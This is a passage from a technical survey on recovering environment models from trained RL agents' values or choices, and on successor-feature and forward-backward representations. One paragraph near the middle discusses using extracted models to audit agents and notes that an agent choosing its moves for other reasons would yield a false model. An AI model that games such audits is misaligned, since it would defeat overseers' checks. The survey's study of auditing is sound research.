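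The paper and its appendices do not report scores for two controls that would help to separate these explanations: a model that predicts no change and a model extracted from an untrained agent. The untrained agent matters because Letcher and colleagues prove that, with as many goals as states, almost any table of Q-values fits exactly one kernel if negative probabilities are allowed. Even random Q-values would therefore almost always yield a unique model, so only the model's accuracy is evidence of learning.

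The comparison of 42 networks is a partial substitute. The extraction method was the same throughout, so the differences in model error must have come from the agents' values. The same pattern appeared during training. This is good evidence that better Reacher agents encode more accurate models. It doesn't show that more accurate models made the agents better, because a larger network could improve both the values and the behaviour.

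Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examine a value function directly, without extracting a model. They studied an agent trained to play the survival game Crafter with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method that learns a policy alongside a value function. They changed one feature of a state, kept everything else fixed, and recorded how the agent's value estimate changed. They conclude that the value function forms a world model after enough training. The method can reveal which features matter to the agent's expected reward, but this is much less information than a transition kernel contains.

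### Compressed value functions

Two-stream networks compress their Q-values into embeddings of k numbers. If k is much smaller than the number of states n, the embeddings might seem to contain too little information to identify a kernel.

For indicator goals, compression usually leaves the solution unique. With one goal per state and episodes that continue after the agent reaches its goal, M = I + γV, where V is the table of state values and the identity matrix I contains the rewards. M is invertible unless V has an eigenvalue of −1/γ, which would be a rare coincidence. The uniqueness comes largely from the rewards, which the outsider already knows.

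The recovered rows may still be inaccurate. All the lists Q(s,a) are combinations of the same k patterns over the goals. The outsider multiplies each list by the same matrix, M⁻¹, so the recovered rows are also combinations of k patterns. A real kernel may need many more. If each of the 68 cells in FourRooms is the certain outcome of some action, the true rows for those actions point in 68 independent directions. With k = 10, the recovered rows can capture at most 10/68, or about 15%, of the true rows' total squared length.

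The three-room example shows the same effect on a small scale. Two numbers per embedding are enough to reproduce the best value for every room and goal, but reproducing the Q-values of all six actions takes three, because the rows of the kernel span three dimensions.

An agent can therefore have good values and a badly blurred kernel. A few broad patterns often miss the small differences between neighbouring states, and the outsider needs those differences to work out which state an action leads to. The theorem about almost every table of Q-values doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees uniqueness but not accuracy, and compressed tables are among the exceptions it doesn't cover.

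### Limits of the method

Letcher and colleagues haven't proved their results for one important case, continuous environments with random transitions and a policy that changes with the goal, but they expect the results to hold there too. Their theory also assumes that the agent observes the full state, and they haven't tested P-learning in very large finite environments.

P-learning is not proposed as a replacement for model-based reinforcement learning. The earlier draft points out that someone who only wants a model, and can still collect data from the environment, would do better to train one from scratch. Extracting a model from an agent is more useful when the agent is already trained and someone wants to inspect it or give it a new task. Even then, P-learning needs the agent's Q-values, and many agents learn only a policy.

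## What an agent's choices alone reveal

Without access to an agent's Q-values, an outsider can only give the agent a goal and watch what it does. Even a perfect policy for one reward contains only a few bits of information about the transition kernel. But an outsider who can give the same agent many well-chosen goals can determine every transition probability from its choices.

The idea that good control requires a model is much older than these results. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the "good regulator theorem" shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby then interpret as a model. By this standard, a policy that takes the same action in every state is also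 a model. Richens and colleagues wanted to show that an agent's choices are enough to determine the environment's transition probabilities.

### Goals with several steps

Goals are built from simple conditions, such as being in room A. The agent may have to meet a condition now, at the next step or eventually (at any later time). A goal can require several conditions in order, and their number is the goal's depth, n.

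A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by following a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair often fails, a competent robot looks for the engineer, so its choice reveals something about how likely the repair is to work.

The agent can be imperfect, but on every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 48% of the time.

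The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, can remember what has happened, and never chooses at random.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an outsider wants to know how often the door in C leads to A. The agent starts in room A, and its goal is to do one of two things:

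- open with "across", then try the door ten times and land in A at most k times
- open with "back", then try the door ten times and land in A more than k times

The opening move doesn't affect the odds, because the agent can always get back to C. It only shows which option the agent has picked. After that, the agent has no influence over where the door leads, so a competent agent picks whichever option is likelier to succeed:

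| k | At most k landings in A | More than k | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | "back" |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | "back" |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | "across" |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | "across" |

The agent switches when k reaches 7, the median number of landings in A, so the door must lead to A between about 65% and 74% of the time. The outsider can estimate the whole transition kernel by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

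An agent's mistakes can make the switching point harder to locate exactly. At k = 7, an agent with a failure rate of 0.4 may choose "back", because 0.383 is more than 0.6 × 0.617. The outsider would then see the switch at 8 instead of 7. At k = 8, the gap between the two values is too wide for the agent to choose wrongly.

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

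|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two conditions to the goal, using the door and landing in the right place, and the opening move adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. The formula comes from a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far the switching point can lie from the average number of landings. For the door, with P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

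| Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10 attempts) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 101 (50 attempts) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 (500 attempts) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

For any fixed failure rate δ below 1, the error goes to zero as the depth n increases. Even an agent that reaches only 10% of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate kernel if it maintains that level on very deep goals. The error falls faster for near-perfect agents, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

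Rare transitions are harder to recover. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to some state, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that such a transition exists.

### Simpler goals

The two options above cover 1,024 sequences of ten attempts between them, including hundreds with at most six landings in A. Cifuentes shows that one sequence per option is enough. The agent chooses between landing in A on r attempts in a row, which has probability pʳ, and missing A on s attempts in a row, which has probability (1 − p)ˢ.

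For the door, the chance of three landings in a row is 0.7³ = 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 chance of missing once, so the agent prefers the three landings. The chance of four in a row is only 0.240, so the agent prefers the single miss. The outsider learns from these choices that p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p, so p must lie between 0.682 and 0.725.

Choices between longer runs narrow the range for p. The agent chooses two misses in a row (probability 0.090) over seven landings in a row (0.082), but ten landings (0.028) over three misses (0.027). Together these choices put p between 0.698 and 0.705.

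Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment but described the guarantee for them as weaker. Cifuentes proves that, for deterministic agents with a failure rate below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the general 1/√n.

The drawback of the simpler goals is that both options soon become almost impossible, whereas with the original goals the better option always succeeds at least half the time. To choose between 33 landings in a row and ten misses, for example, the agent has to compare chances of about 8 and 6 in a million. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost never receive a reward for choosing correctly, so ordinary training does little to teach it to make such choices.

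### Why goals met in one step reveal nothing

Suppose the agent has to meet every goal at the next step. An agent in C whose goal is A takes the door. This choice shows only that the door is at least as likely as staying to lead to A. Both probabilities could be close to 0 or both close to 1.

Richens and colleagues prove this by considering an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are. So the policy of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability. Its choices do rule out some combinations of probabilities, such as a building where staying leads to A more often than the door does, but they never narrow the range for any one probability.

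Longer goals reveal more about an action's probabilities because they make the agent weigh that action's outcomes against each other. With a one-step goal, the agent's choice compares the door with staying, and an outside observer knows neither probability. If the agent must instead choose between three landings in a row and one miss, its choice compares p³ with 1 − p, where the chance of landing, p, is the only unknown.

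### An experiment on agents with built-in models

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, five actions, and at most five possible outcomes per action. They gave the agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and asked them to choose between goals of depths up to 600. The average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 with the least experience and a depth of 10, and 0.031 with the most experience and a depth of 200 or more.

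Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The extracted kernels were still fairly accurate, which suggests that a low average failure rate can be enough.

However, according to the paper's appendix, the agents were model-based. Each one estimated a kernel from its experience and used it to calculate which option was likelier. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

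The remaining errors seem to come from the agents' own models. For agents with 500 steps of experience, deeper goals reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, almost exactly the error of the best extracted kernels.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see

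Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below 0.5. The method needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options achieves at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the environment.

An agent with a lower failure rate can't always do this. With δ = 0.2, it has to favour an option whose chance of success is above 62.5%. The outsider looks for the value of k at which the agent's preference changes. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With 50 attempts at the door and δ = 0.2, the error can be as large as 0.12, compared with 0.07.

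The outsider also needs to know how likely the agent is to choose each action, which means asking each question many times. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists a similar open problem for an earlier theorem about agents that adapt to changed environments. The problem is to find how many sampled actions are needed to recover a model.

The theorem still holds if the agent can't see what state it is in. Suppose the three rooms are completely dark and feel identical. An agent that moves at random will eventually be in C and take the door, which still leads to A 70% of the time. If the goal is to land in A on three attempts in a row, moving at random succeeds with probability 0.343. No agent can do better, and the only decision that matters is the first move.

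This is possible because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false. The goals also refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in the dark building could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door.

The test goals therefore measure a much narrower ability than navigation. For each transition, the agent needs to know one probability and use it once. An agent could find its way to any room quickly and still choose badly between three landings and one miss, because ordinary navigation doesn't require that comparison. The theorem applies to agents that are good at these particular goals, but it doesn't show whether real agents are.

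### Agents that get worse at longer goals

The guarantee improves with depth only if the failure rate stays the same. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the failure rate usually rises with depth. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving some goal is 90% of the best possible. If it has to achieve the goal repeatedly, returning to its starting point each time, its relative success falls to 48% after seven rounds and below 10% after 22. With enough rounds, its failure rate will exceed any fixed level below 1.

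This affects the error bound, which depends on (n − 1)(1 − δ). Each round adds to the depth but reduces 1 − δ by a tenth. For this agent, the bound is tightest after nine or ten rounds and then loosens.

Lu and colleagues prove their result for imperfect agents that are deterministic and Markovian, meaning that the goal and current state alone determine each action. This restriction is severe because goals with several steps often require memory, which the agents in the original theorem have. The proof also assumes that in each round the agent behaves as it would if given only the original goal, but a goal-conditioned policy could behave differently when the goal is to repeat the original one.

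The result doesn't contradict the original theorem, which assumes a particular failure rate at a particular depth. But errors tend to accumulate over long tasks, so a failure rate that stays constant as depth increases is a strong assumption.

Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time and certifying only those the agent handles well. In their version, the agent chooses between landing in A exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. With ten attempts at the door, it prefers seven landings (0.267) to six (0.200), and also to eight (0.233). This puts p between 7/11 and 8/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.682. With N attempts and a failure rate below 0.5, the error is at most

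1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, this comes to 0.007 for the door, compared with 0.046 from the original bound. But the second term doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows. With δ = 0.1 it stays at 0.026, so the original bound eventually becomes tighter.

The method certifies a transition by checking whether its true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data, falls within the range implied by the agent's choices. Because it needs this value in advance, the method can't discover unknown transition probabilities. Anyone who has the true probability could also compare it directly with the estimate from the agent's choices, so a certificate is mainly useful for showing where in the environment the agent is reliable.

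The agents in the main tests again planned with a kernel estimated from random experience. In a 20-state environment, the method certified 26% of the sampled transitions with 25 attempts and δ = 0.01, but only 3% with 400 attempts. In a 625-cell maze, agents followed near-optimal routes when the task depended on certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when it depended on uncertified ones.

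The results were less favourable in a further test based on an Atari game, where the average error at δ = 0.01 rose from 0.028 to 0.053 as n increased from 10 to 100. If this average covers only certified transitions, as in the main tests, it exceeds the bound, which is about 0.01 at n = 100.

### Which rewards determine the kernel

The results so far use goals designed to expose particular probabilities. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what an outsider could learn from the optimal actions under ordinary discounting for every reward of a given form. The answer depends on which variables the reward can be a function of.

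An agent's choices reveal the least when rewards depend only on the state, r(s). One of Batra's examples has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. Action b is always more likely than a to lead to state 1, so the agent should choose b whenever state 1 has the higher reward. The probability that b leads from state 0 to state 1 is 0.6 in one kernel and 0.5 in another, but both kernels have the same optimal actions for every reward r(s).

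The agent's choices reveal more when rewards can depend on both the state and the action, r(s,a). The outsider can offer a bonus for one action and increase it until the agent switches to that action. The bonus at that point measures how much better the agent's original choice was. Batra proves that the optimal actions for all rewards of this form determine every such difference, under every policy. But a family of kernels is usually still consistent with those actions.

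The three-room building illustrates this if "stay" and "back" sometimes fail. Here are two versions, with γ = 0.9. Each cell gives the probabilities of ending up in A, B and C:

| Room and action | Building with a 70% door | Building with an 80% door |
|---|---|---|
| C, "door" | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| C, "stay" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.128, 0.072, 0.8 |
| A or B, "back" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.028, 0.172, 0.8 |
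| A, "across" | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| B, "across" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

In the building with the 80% door, both actions in C lead to A more often. The value of each changes by the same amount, 0.09 × (V(A) − V(B)), so the best choice in C stays the same. The value of C also changes by this amount, but the value of "back" stays the same because "back" now leads to A less often and to B more often, which exactly cancels the change in C. Every reward of the form r(s,a) therefore has the same optimal actions in both buildings.

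With |S| states and |A| actions per state, the set of all kernels has |A||S|(|S| − 1) dimensions. When no probability is zero, the kernels that fit the optimal actions form a family with |S|(|S| − 1) dimensions. For 20 states and five actions, that is 380 dimensions out of 1,900. Zero probabilities can reduce the ambiguity. In the original building, most outcomes are certain, and changing the kernel in this way would require a negative probability, so these optimal actions do determine the kernel.

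Rewards that also depend on the next state, r(s,a,s′), usually let the outsider determine the transition probabilities. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 3 if the door leads to A, −7 if it leads to B, and no other rewards. If p = 0.7, the expected reward for taking the door is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, and the agent is indifferent between the door and staying. If p = 0.8, the expected reward is 1, and the agent should take the door. By varying the two rewards, the outsider can find p exactly.

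This doesn't work directly in a state with only one action, because the agent has no choice there. Batra proves that the agent's choices can fail to reveal the transition probabilities for such a state only if rewarding visits to it never changes the best action in any state. If at least one state offers a choice, almost no transition kernel with all positive probabilities meets this condition.

These results assume that the outsider knows the optimal actions for infinitely many rewards. Batra leaves open how much the outsider could learn from the optimal actions for finitely many rewards, and what happens when the agent's actions are only approximately optimal.

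### How the results fit together

| Data | Reward or goal | Horizon | What the data determine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values for enough goals | r(s′) | discounted future | the kernel | Letcher and colleagues |
| Choices of a perfect agent | be in a given set of states next | one step | no single probability | Richens and colleagues |
| Choices, with failure rate δ | either-or sequences | n sub-goals, no time limit | each probability, with an error that shrinks as n grows | Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes |
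| Choices and the true probability | exactly r or r + 1 landings | N attempts, no time limit | probabilities of certified transitions | Lu and colleagues |
| Optimal actions for every reward | r(s) | discounted future | less than with r(s,a) | Batra |
| Optimal actions for every reward | r(s,a) | discounted future | differences in value between actions | Batra |
| Optimal actions for every reward | r(s,a,s′) | discounted future | the kernel, with rare exceptions | Batra |

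The number of rewards doesn't explain these differences, since even infinitely many rewards of the form r(s) can leave the transition kernel undetermined. Choices alone can reveal the kernel only if the reward makes the agent weigh an action's possible outcomes against each other.

Batra's bet can reveal transition probabilities in a single step because it assigns different rewards to different outcomes of the same action. The one-step goals of Richens and colleagues can't, because they are all-or-nothing and treat every action alike. A longer horizon helps because it allows goals with repeated attempts, such as three landings against one miss, which change the odds instead of the rewards. Q-values already contain amounts of reward, so rewards that depend only on the state are enough to recover the transition kernel from them.

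### What the choices do not reveal

None of these theorems shows that an agent plans, because an agent could pass every test with a list of the right opening moves, one for each goal. The list would let an outsider narrow down p just as well as the choices of an agent that had calculated them, but only the outsider's algorithm would turn the list into a probability.

The agent's network must contain the information, since its activations determine the agent's choices, but a simple probe may not be able to decode it. Levine similarly notes that the earlier theorem on changed environments does not establish how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all.

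Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and argue that this removes a major reason for avoiding explicit models. The conclusion is correct in the sense that the policy of any agent that meets their conditions encodes the kernel. But the theorem applies however the agent was trained, so it doesn't show that designers have to build in a model, or that agents with a built-in model would learn faster.

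An extracted model may also be wrong. If the agent mistakenly prefers four landings in a row to one miss, the outsider will conclude that p is at least 0.725. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent chooses well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it matches the environment. Lu and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show whether it matches, because an incompetent agent's behaviour can look competent under a different kernel.

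Despite these limits, extracted models could be useful for auditing agents. Several safety proposals require an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, and people may not have one if the agent understands the environment better than they do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself, since their theorem guarantees greater accuracy as agents get better at long tasks. Lu and colleagues propose a narrower audit that covers only certified transitions, in a test environment that the auditors trust. Neither is practical yet for large systems. Even the 20-state environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and estimating each one from 50 attempts takes about six questions with an efficient search. Auditors of a real system would first have to list its states, then get the agent to pursue goals unlike anything in its normal work. If the agent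 chose its opening moves for any reason other than achieving those goals, the audit would produce a false model.

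## Representations built to serve every reward

An outside observer can recover the transition kernel from an agent's values or choices, but this takes a separate calculation and does not help the agent. Other methods train the agent to store what it learns about the dynamics in a form that lets it compute values for any reward almost immediately.

The oldest such form is Peter Dayan's successor representation, the matrix M^π, which gives one policy's values for any reward. But for an environment with a million states, the matrix has a trillion entries, and a new reward usually requires a different policy.

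### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

In 2017 André Barreto and colleagues reduced the size by replacing states with features. A feature map φ(s) describes each state with a few numbers. The successor features of a policy are the discounted sums of these numbers that the agent can expect:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ]

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = w·φ(s), the Q-value is the same weighted sum of successor features:

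Q^π(s,a) = w·ψ^π(s,a)

This works because the weights are constants and can be taken outside the average. An agent that doesn't know the weights can estimate them by linear regression on a sample of states and their rewards, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

The agent can find a policy for the new reward using generalised policy improvement. It keeps the successor features of several policies it learned earlier. In each state, it computes the Q-value of every action under each of these policies and takes the action with the highest value.

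Suppose the agent in the three rooms never stops, and has already learned two policies. "Shuttle" takes the door from C and then goes back and forth between A and B. "Home" returns to C and stays there. The two features count arrivals in A and arrivals in B. A new task then pays 1 for each arrival in A and −1 for each arrival in B. With γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

| Room and action | Arrivals in A and B, then "shuttle" | Arrivals in A and B, then "home" | Higher Q-value |
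|---|---|---|---|
| C, "door" | 5.105, 4.895 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| C, "stay" | 4.595, 4.405 | 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| A, "back" | 4.595, 4.405 | 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| A, "across" | 4.737, 5.263 | 0, 1 | −0.53 |
| B, "back" | 4.595, 4.405 | 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| B, "across" | 5.263, 4.737 | 1, 0 | 1.00 |

The agent takes the door from C, goes back from A and goes across from B, a combination that neither old policy contains. Starting in C, the agent collects 3.13 with the new policy, compared with 0.21 with "shuttle" and 0 with "home", and no other policy does better.

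With exact successor features, the new policy is never worse than any of the old ones. If the agent picks one action this way and then follows the old policy that gave that action its high value, it does at least as well as it would by following any single old policy from the start. Choosing each later action the same way never makes the result worse. The new policy isn't guaranteed to be the best one, which may require behaviour unlike that of any old policy.

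### One network for a whole family of policies

Keeping separate successor features for every policy has the same weakness as keeping a separate demon for every question. Borsa and colleagues therefore combined successor features with UVFAs. Their network ψ(s,a,z) takes an extra input z, a list of reward weights that serves as a code for the policy. The policy π_z picks the action with the highest ψ(s,a,z)·z.

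For a new reward with weights w, the agent can set z = w and rely on the network to generalise, as a UVFA does. It can also run the network on several codes from training and apply generalised policy improvement to the outputs. An ordinary UVFA has to learn how values depend on the reward, but here the dot product gives that dependence for any fixed policy, so the network only has to learn how the agent's future changes with its policy.

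Someone still has to choose the features, and the method can only represent rewards that are weighted sums of them. An agent that should be able to reach any state needs one feature per state, which means infinitely many in a continuous space.

### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier removed the need to choose features in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. Their forward-backward (FB) method learns two networks. The forward network F(s,a,z) summarises where the agent is likely to go after action a if it then follows policy π_z. The backward network B(s′) summarises how the agent can get to s′. Each outputs d numbers, and training aims for

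M^{π_z}(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. The policy π_z picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

If the factorisation is exact, the agent can find an optimal policy for any reward r without planning. The original theorem covers rewards on state-action pairs, but the argument is the same for rewards on states:

1. Under any policy π_z, the Q-value for r is the sum of M^{π_z}(s,a,s′) r(s′) over all states s′.
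2. Substituting the factorisation gives F(s,a,z)·z_r, where z_r is the sum of ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′). This code depends only on the reward.
3. If the agent uses z_r as its policy code, its Q-values are F(s,a,z_r)·z_r. By definition, its policy picks the action for which this number is highest.
4. The policy therefore always picks the best action according to its own Q-values. By the Bellman equation, such a policy is optimal.

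The three-room example has a simple exact solution. If the data contain each room equally often, let the function B equal (3, 0, 0) for room A, (0, 3, 0) for room B and (0, 0, 3) for room C. The code z_r is then the list of rewards for the three rooms. For the task that gives a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B, it is (1, −1, 0). F(C, door, z_r) lists the discounted arrivals in each room under the best policy, (4.53, 1.40, 4.07). Its dot product with the code is 3.13, the value found above.

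The agent estimates z_r by averaging r(s)B(s) over states whose rewards it knows. These states must come from the same distribution as the training data. If 60% of the sample came from room A and 20% from each of the others, the estimate would be (1.8, −0.6, 0), as if the reward in A were three times the size of the penalty in B.

For a single goal g, the code is B(g). Touati and Ollivier also subtracted the codes of forbidden states, and added the codes of two targets to make the agent go to the nearer one. This works because the summed code selects a new policy, whereas the two targets' values each assume a different policy and so can't be added to get the same result. Trained agents carried out such tasks in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man, although Touati and Ollivier show these results only as example trajectories.

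### Training without rewards

Training uses transitions (s, a, s′), random policy codes z, and states x drawn independently from the data. One part of the update moves F(s,a,z)·B(x) towards γ times the same product for the next state and the action π_z would take there. The other part raises F(s,a,z)·B(s′), because the agent reached s′. As in Blier and Ollivier's unbiased goal-reaching update, this split means learning doesn't depend on rare successes.

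The agent's choices depend only on the product F(s,a,z)·z, so *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) adds a loss that focuses training on this product.

A guarantee still holds when training is imperfect. If F·B differs from the true ratio M/ρ by at most ε on average, the policy for r falls short of the best possible return by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100, and an error of 0.01 lowers it by at most 3. However, the ratio averages 100, so an error of 0.01 requires F·B to be accurate to one part in 10,000.

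Touati and Ollivier describe FB as similar to a model of the environment that never has to generate trajectories. If the factorisation is exact, F and B determine the transition kernel, as does any exact successor measure over all states and actions. A small d makes the recovered kernel less precise, as compressing Q-values does.

### What a finite dimension discards

The exact solution for the three rooms uses one number per room. In larger environments, d has to be much smaller than the number of states, so the representation loses some differences between rewards.

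Suppose d = 2, and the backward network gives rooms A and B the same code, (3, 0), while C gets (0, 3). The reward of 1 in A and −1 in B now has the code (0, 0). Every action scores 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing, even though the best policy would collect 3.13. A reward of 1 in both A and B still has a nonzero code, because the two contributions add up.

Broad patterns over the states dominate the successor measure, as they do for a random walk, so a trained network's low-rank approximation tends to keep them and lose local detail. The agent should therefore do well on smooth rewards spread over a large region and worse on a reward in one exact spot. In the four-room grid-world, agents with d = 25 often stopped right next to the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man and the robot-arm task, performance rose with d, and the best setting matched a goal-conditioned deep Q-network. The Q-network needed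 hindsight relabelling to learn anything in Ms. Pac-Man, and FB, which doesn't use it, learned faster.

Training B on only part of the state is one way to make good use of a limited d. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave B just the player's coordinates, while F still received the screen images. The agent can then optimise any reward that depends only on position, but can't represent others, such as a reward for eating a particular pellet.

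Some objectives can't be written as a sum of rewards. For example, if an agent must spend equal time in every room, the value of another visit to one room depends on how much time it has spent in the others. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends forward-backward (FB) representations to such objectives by training policies that act partly at random and then searching among them. In theory the method can retrieve every such policy, but only if the representation has infinitely many dimensions.

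### Do exact representations exist, and does training find them?

Touati and Ollivier showed that exact FB representations exist in finite environments when d is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that d must be at least the number of state-action pairs. This is because the successor measure over pairs is an invertible matrix, so its rank equals the number of pairs, while the product of F and B has rank at most d. The three rooms have six pairs, so rewards on pairs need six numbers. Three were enough above because the rewards depended only on the room. In a continuous environment, no finite d makes the representation exact.

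They also prove that for any smaller d, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted Q-values. These are rewards whose code is zero, such as the one that is 1 in A and −1 in B. The errors grow without limit because the proof multiplies such a reward by larger and larger numbers, and the correct Q-values grow at the same rate. The more serious problem is that the agent can't distinguish such a reward from no reward at all, and more training can't fix this.

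Their other objection concerns convergence. F determines the policy, and the policy determines the successor measure that F has to match, so every update to F also changes its target. The usual proof that Bellman updates converge relies on each update bringing any two estimates closer together by a factor of γ. Zheng and colleagues show that FB's updates lack this property, so the usual proof doesn't apply. FB may still converge, but they leave that as an open problem.

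In an environment with three states and three actions, where the correct values can be calculated, FB's estimates of the successor measure ratio still had an error of about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. Its predicted Q-values also failed a basic consistency test, which checks that rescaling all rewards or adding a constant to them changes the Q-values accordingly. Changing the learning rate, the network or the environment didn't remove the problem. An agent might still act well with errors this small, but FB should be more accurate in an environment this simple.

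### One step of improvement

Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler method, one-step FB, in which F(s,a) and B(s′) learn the successor measure of the policy that collected the data. That policy stays fixed during this part of training, so the target no longer changes. For a new reward, the agent computes z_r as before and picks the action with the highest F(s,a)·z_r. This is generalised policy improvement with a single old policy. A contrastive critic also starts with predictions about the behaviour in the recorded data.

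In the three-state environment, one-step FB reached errors below 0.0000001 within 40,000 steps. The comparison with FB somewhat favors one-step FB, which only has to fit one policy, while FB has to fit a family of policies and find the best one for each reward.

However, one step of improvement may not be enough. Suppose the data come from the "home" policy with occasional tries of other actions, and a new task gives a reward of −1 in A and 2 in B. Taking the door and then going straight home is worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, so an agent that improves on the "home" policy by one step stays in C and gets no reward. The best policy takes the door, crosses from A to B and then returns to C, which is worth 4.70.

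On standard benchmarks this limitation seems to matter less than stable training. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods with five others, all trained on recordings without rewards. The first four rows are simulated bodies and a robot arm, scored by total reward. The rest are OGBench tasks, scored by success rate in per cent:

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
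| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant, large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant, maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| One cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with drawer and window | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| One cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

One-step FB beat FB in eight of the table's ten rows. Zheng and colleagues report the average improvement as both 24% and a factor of 1.4. Averaging the ratios from each row with equal weight gives 1.4, but this method counts a rise from 2% to 3% as a 50% improvement.

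Both methods did badly at moving a single cube when they were given its coordinates instead of images. The best method on that task, HILP, learns an embedding in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. Zheng and colleagues suspect that FB struggles because it reduces a goal with an all-or-nothing reward to the encoding of a single state. If so, FB is weakest on the most common kind of goal, even though it was designed to handle every reward.

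Increasing d didn't reliably help one-step FB either. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 25 to 512 and found that 50 was enough for the simulated bodies. Touati and Ollivier had seen steady gains from larger d, but on simpler tasks.

### Dependence on the training data

All of these methods can learn only about transitions in their data. If the agent has never tried the door, F(C, door, z) is a guess, and picking the action with the highest score favours guesses that are too high. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* measured this effect with FB in a maze where the highest possible return is 1,000. As the data became scarcer or less varied, predicted Q-values rose, while policies earned low returns.

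Researchers usually avoid the problem by collecting data with an algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that running such an algorithm on real equipment may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Data from a real robot are likely to be less varied, and the methods would probably do worse with such data.

The agent can also direct its own exploration. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) trains several forward networks that share one backward network. The agent collects more data by following policies whose Q-values differ across the forward networks. In several simulated control tasks, FB needed considerably less data with this strategy than with exploration methods that don't take into account what FB has yet to learn.

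Varied data aren't always better, though. Zheng and colleagues found that, in two of OGBench's mazes, FB and one-step FB both did worse with recordings of highly inefficient exploration than with recordings of purposeful navigation. They suggest that the exploration recordings add noise to the estimate of z_r.

### Behavioural foundation models

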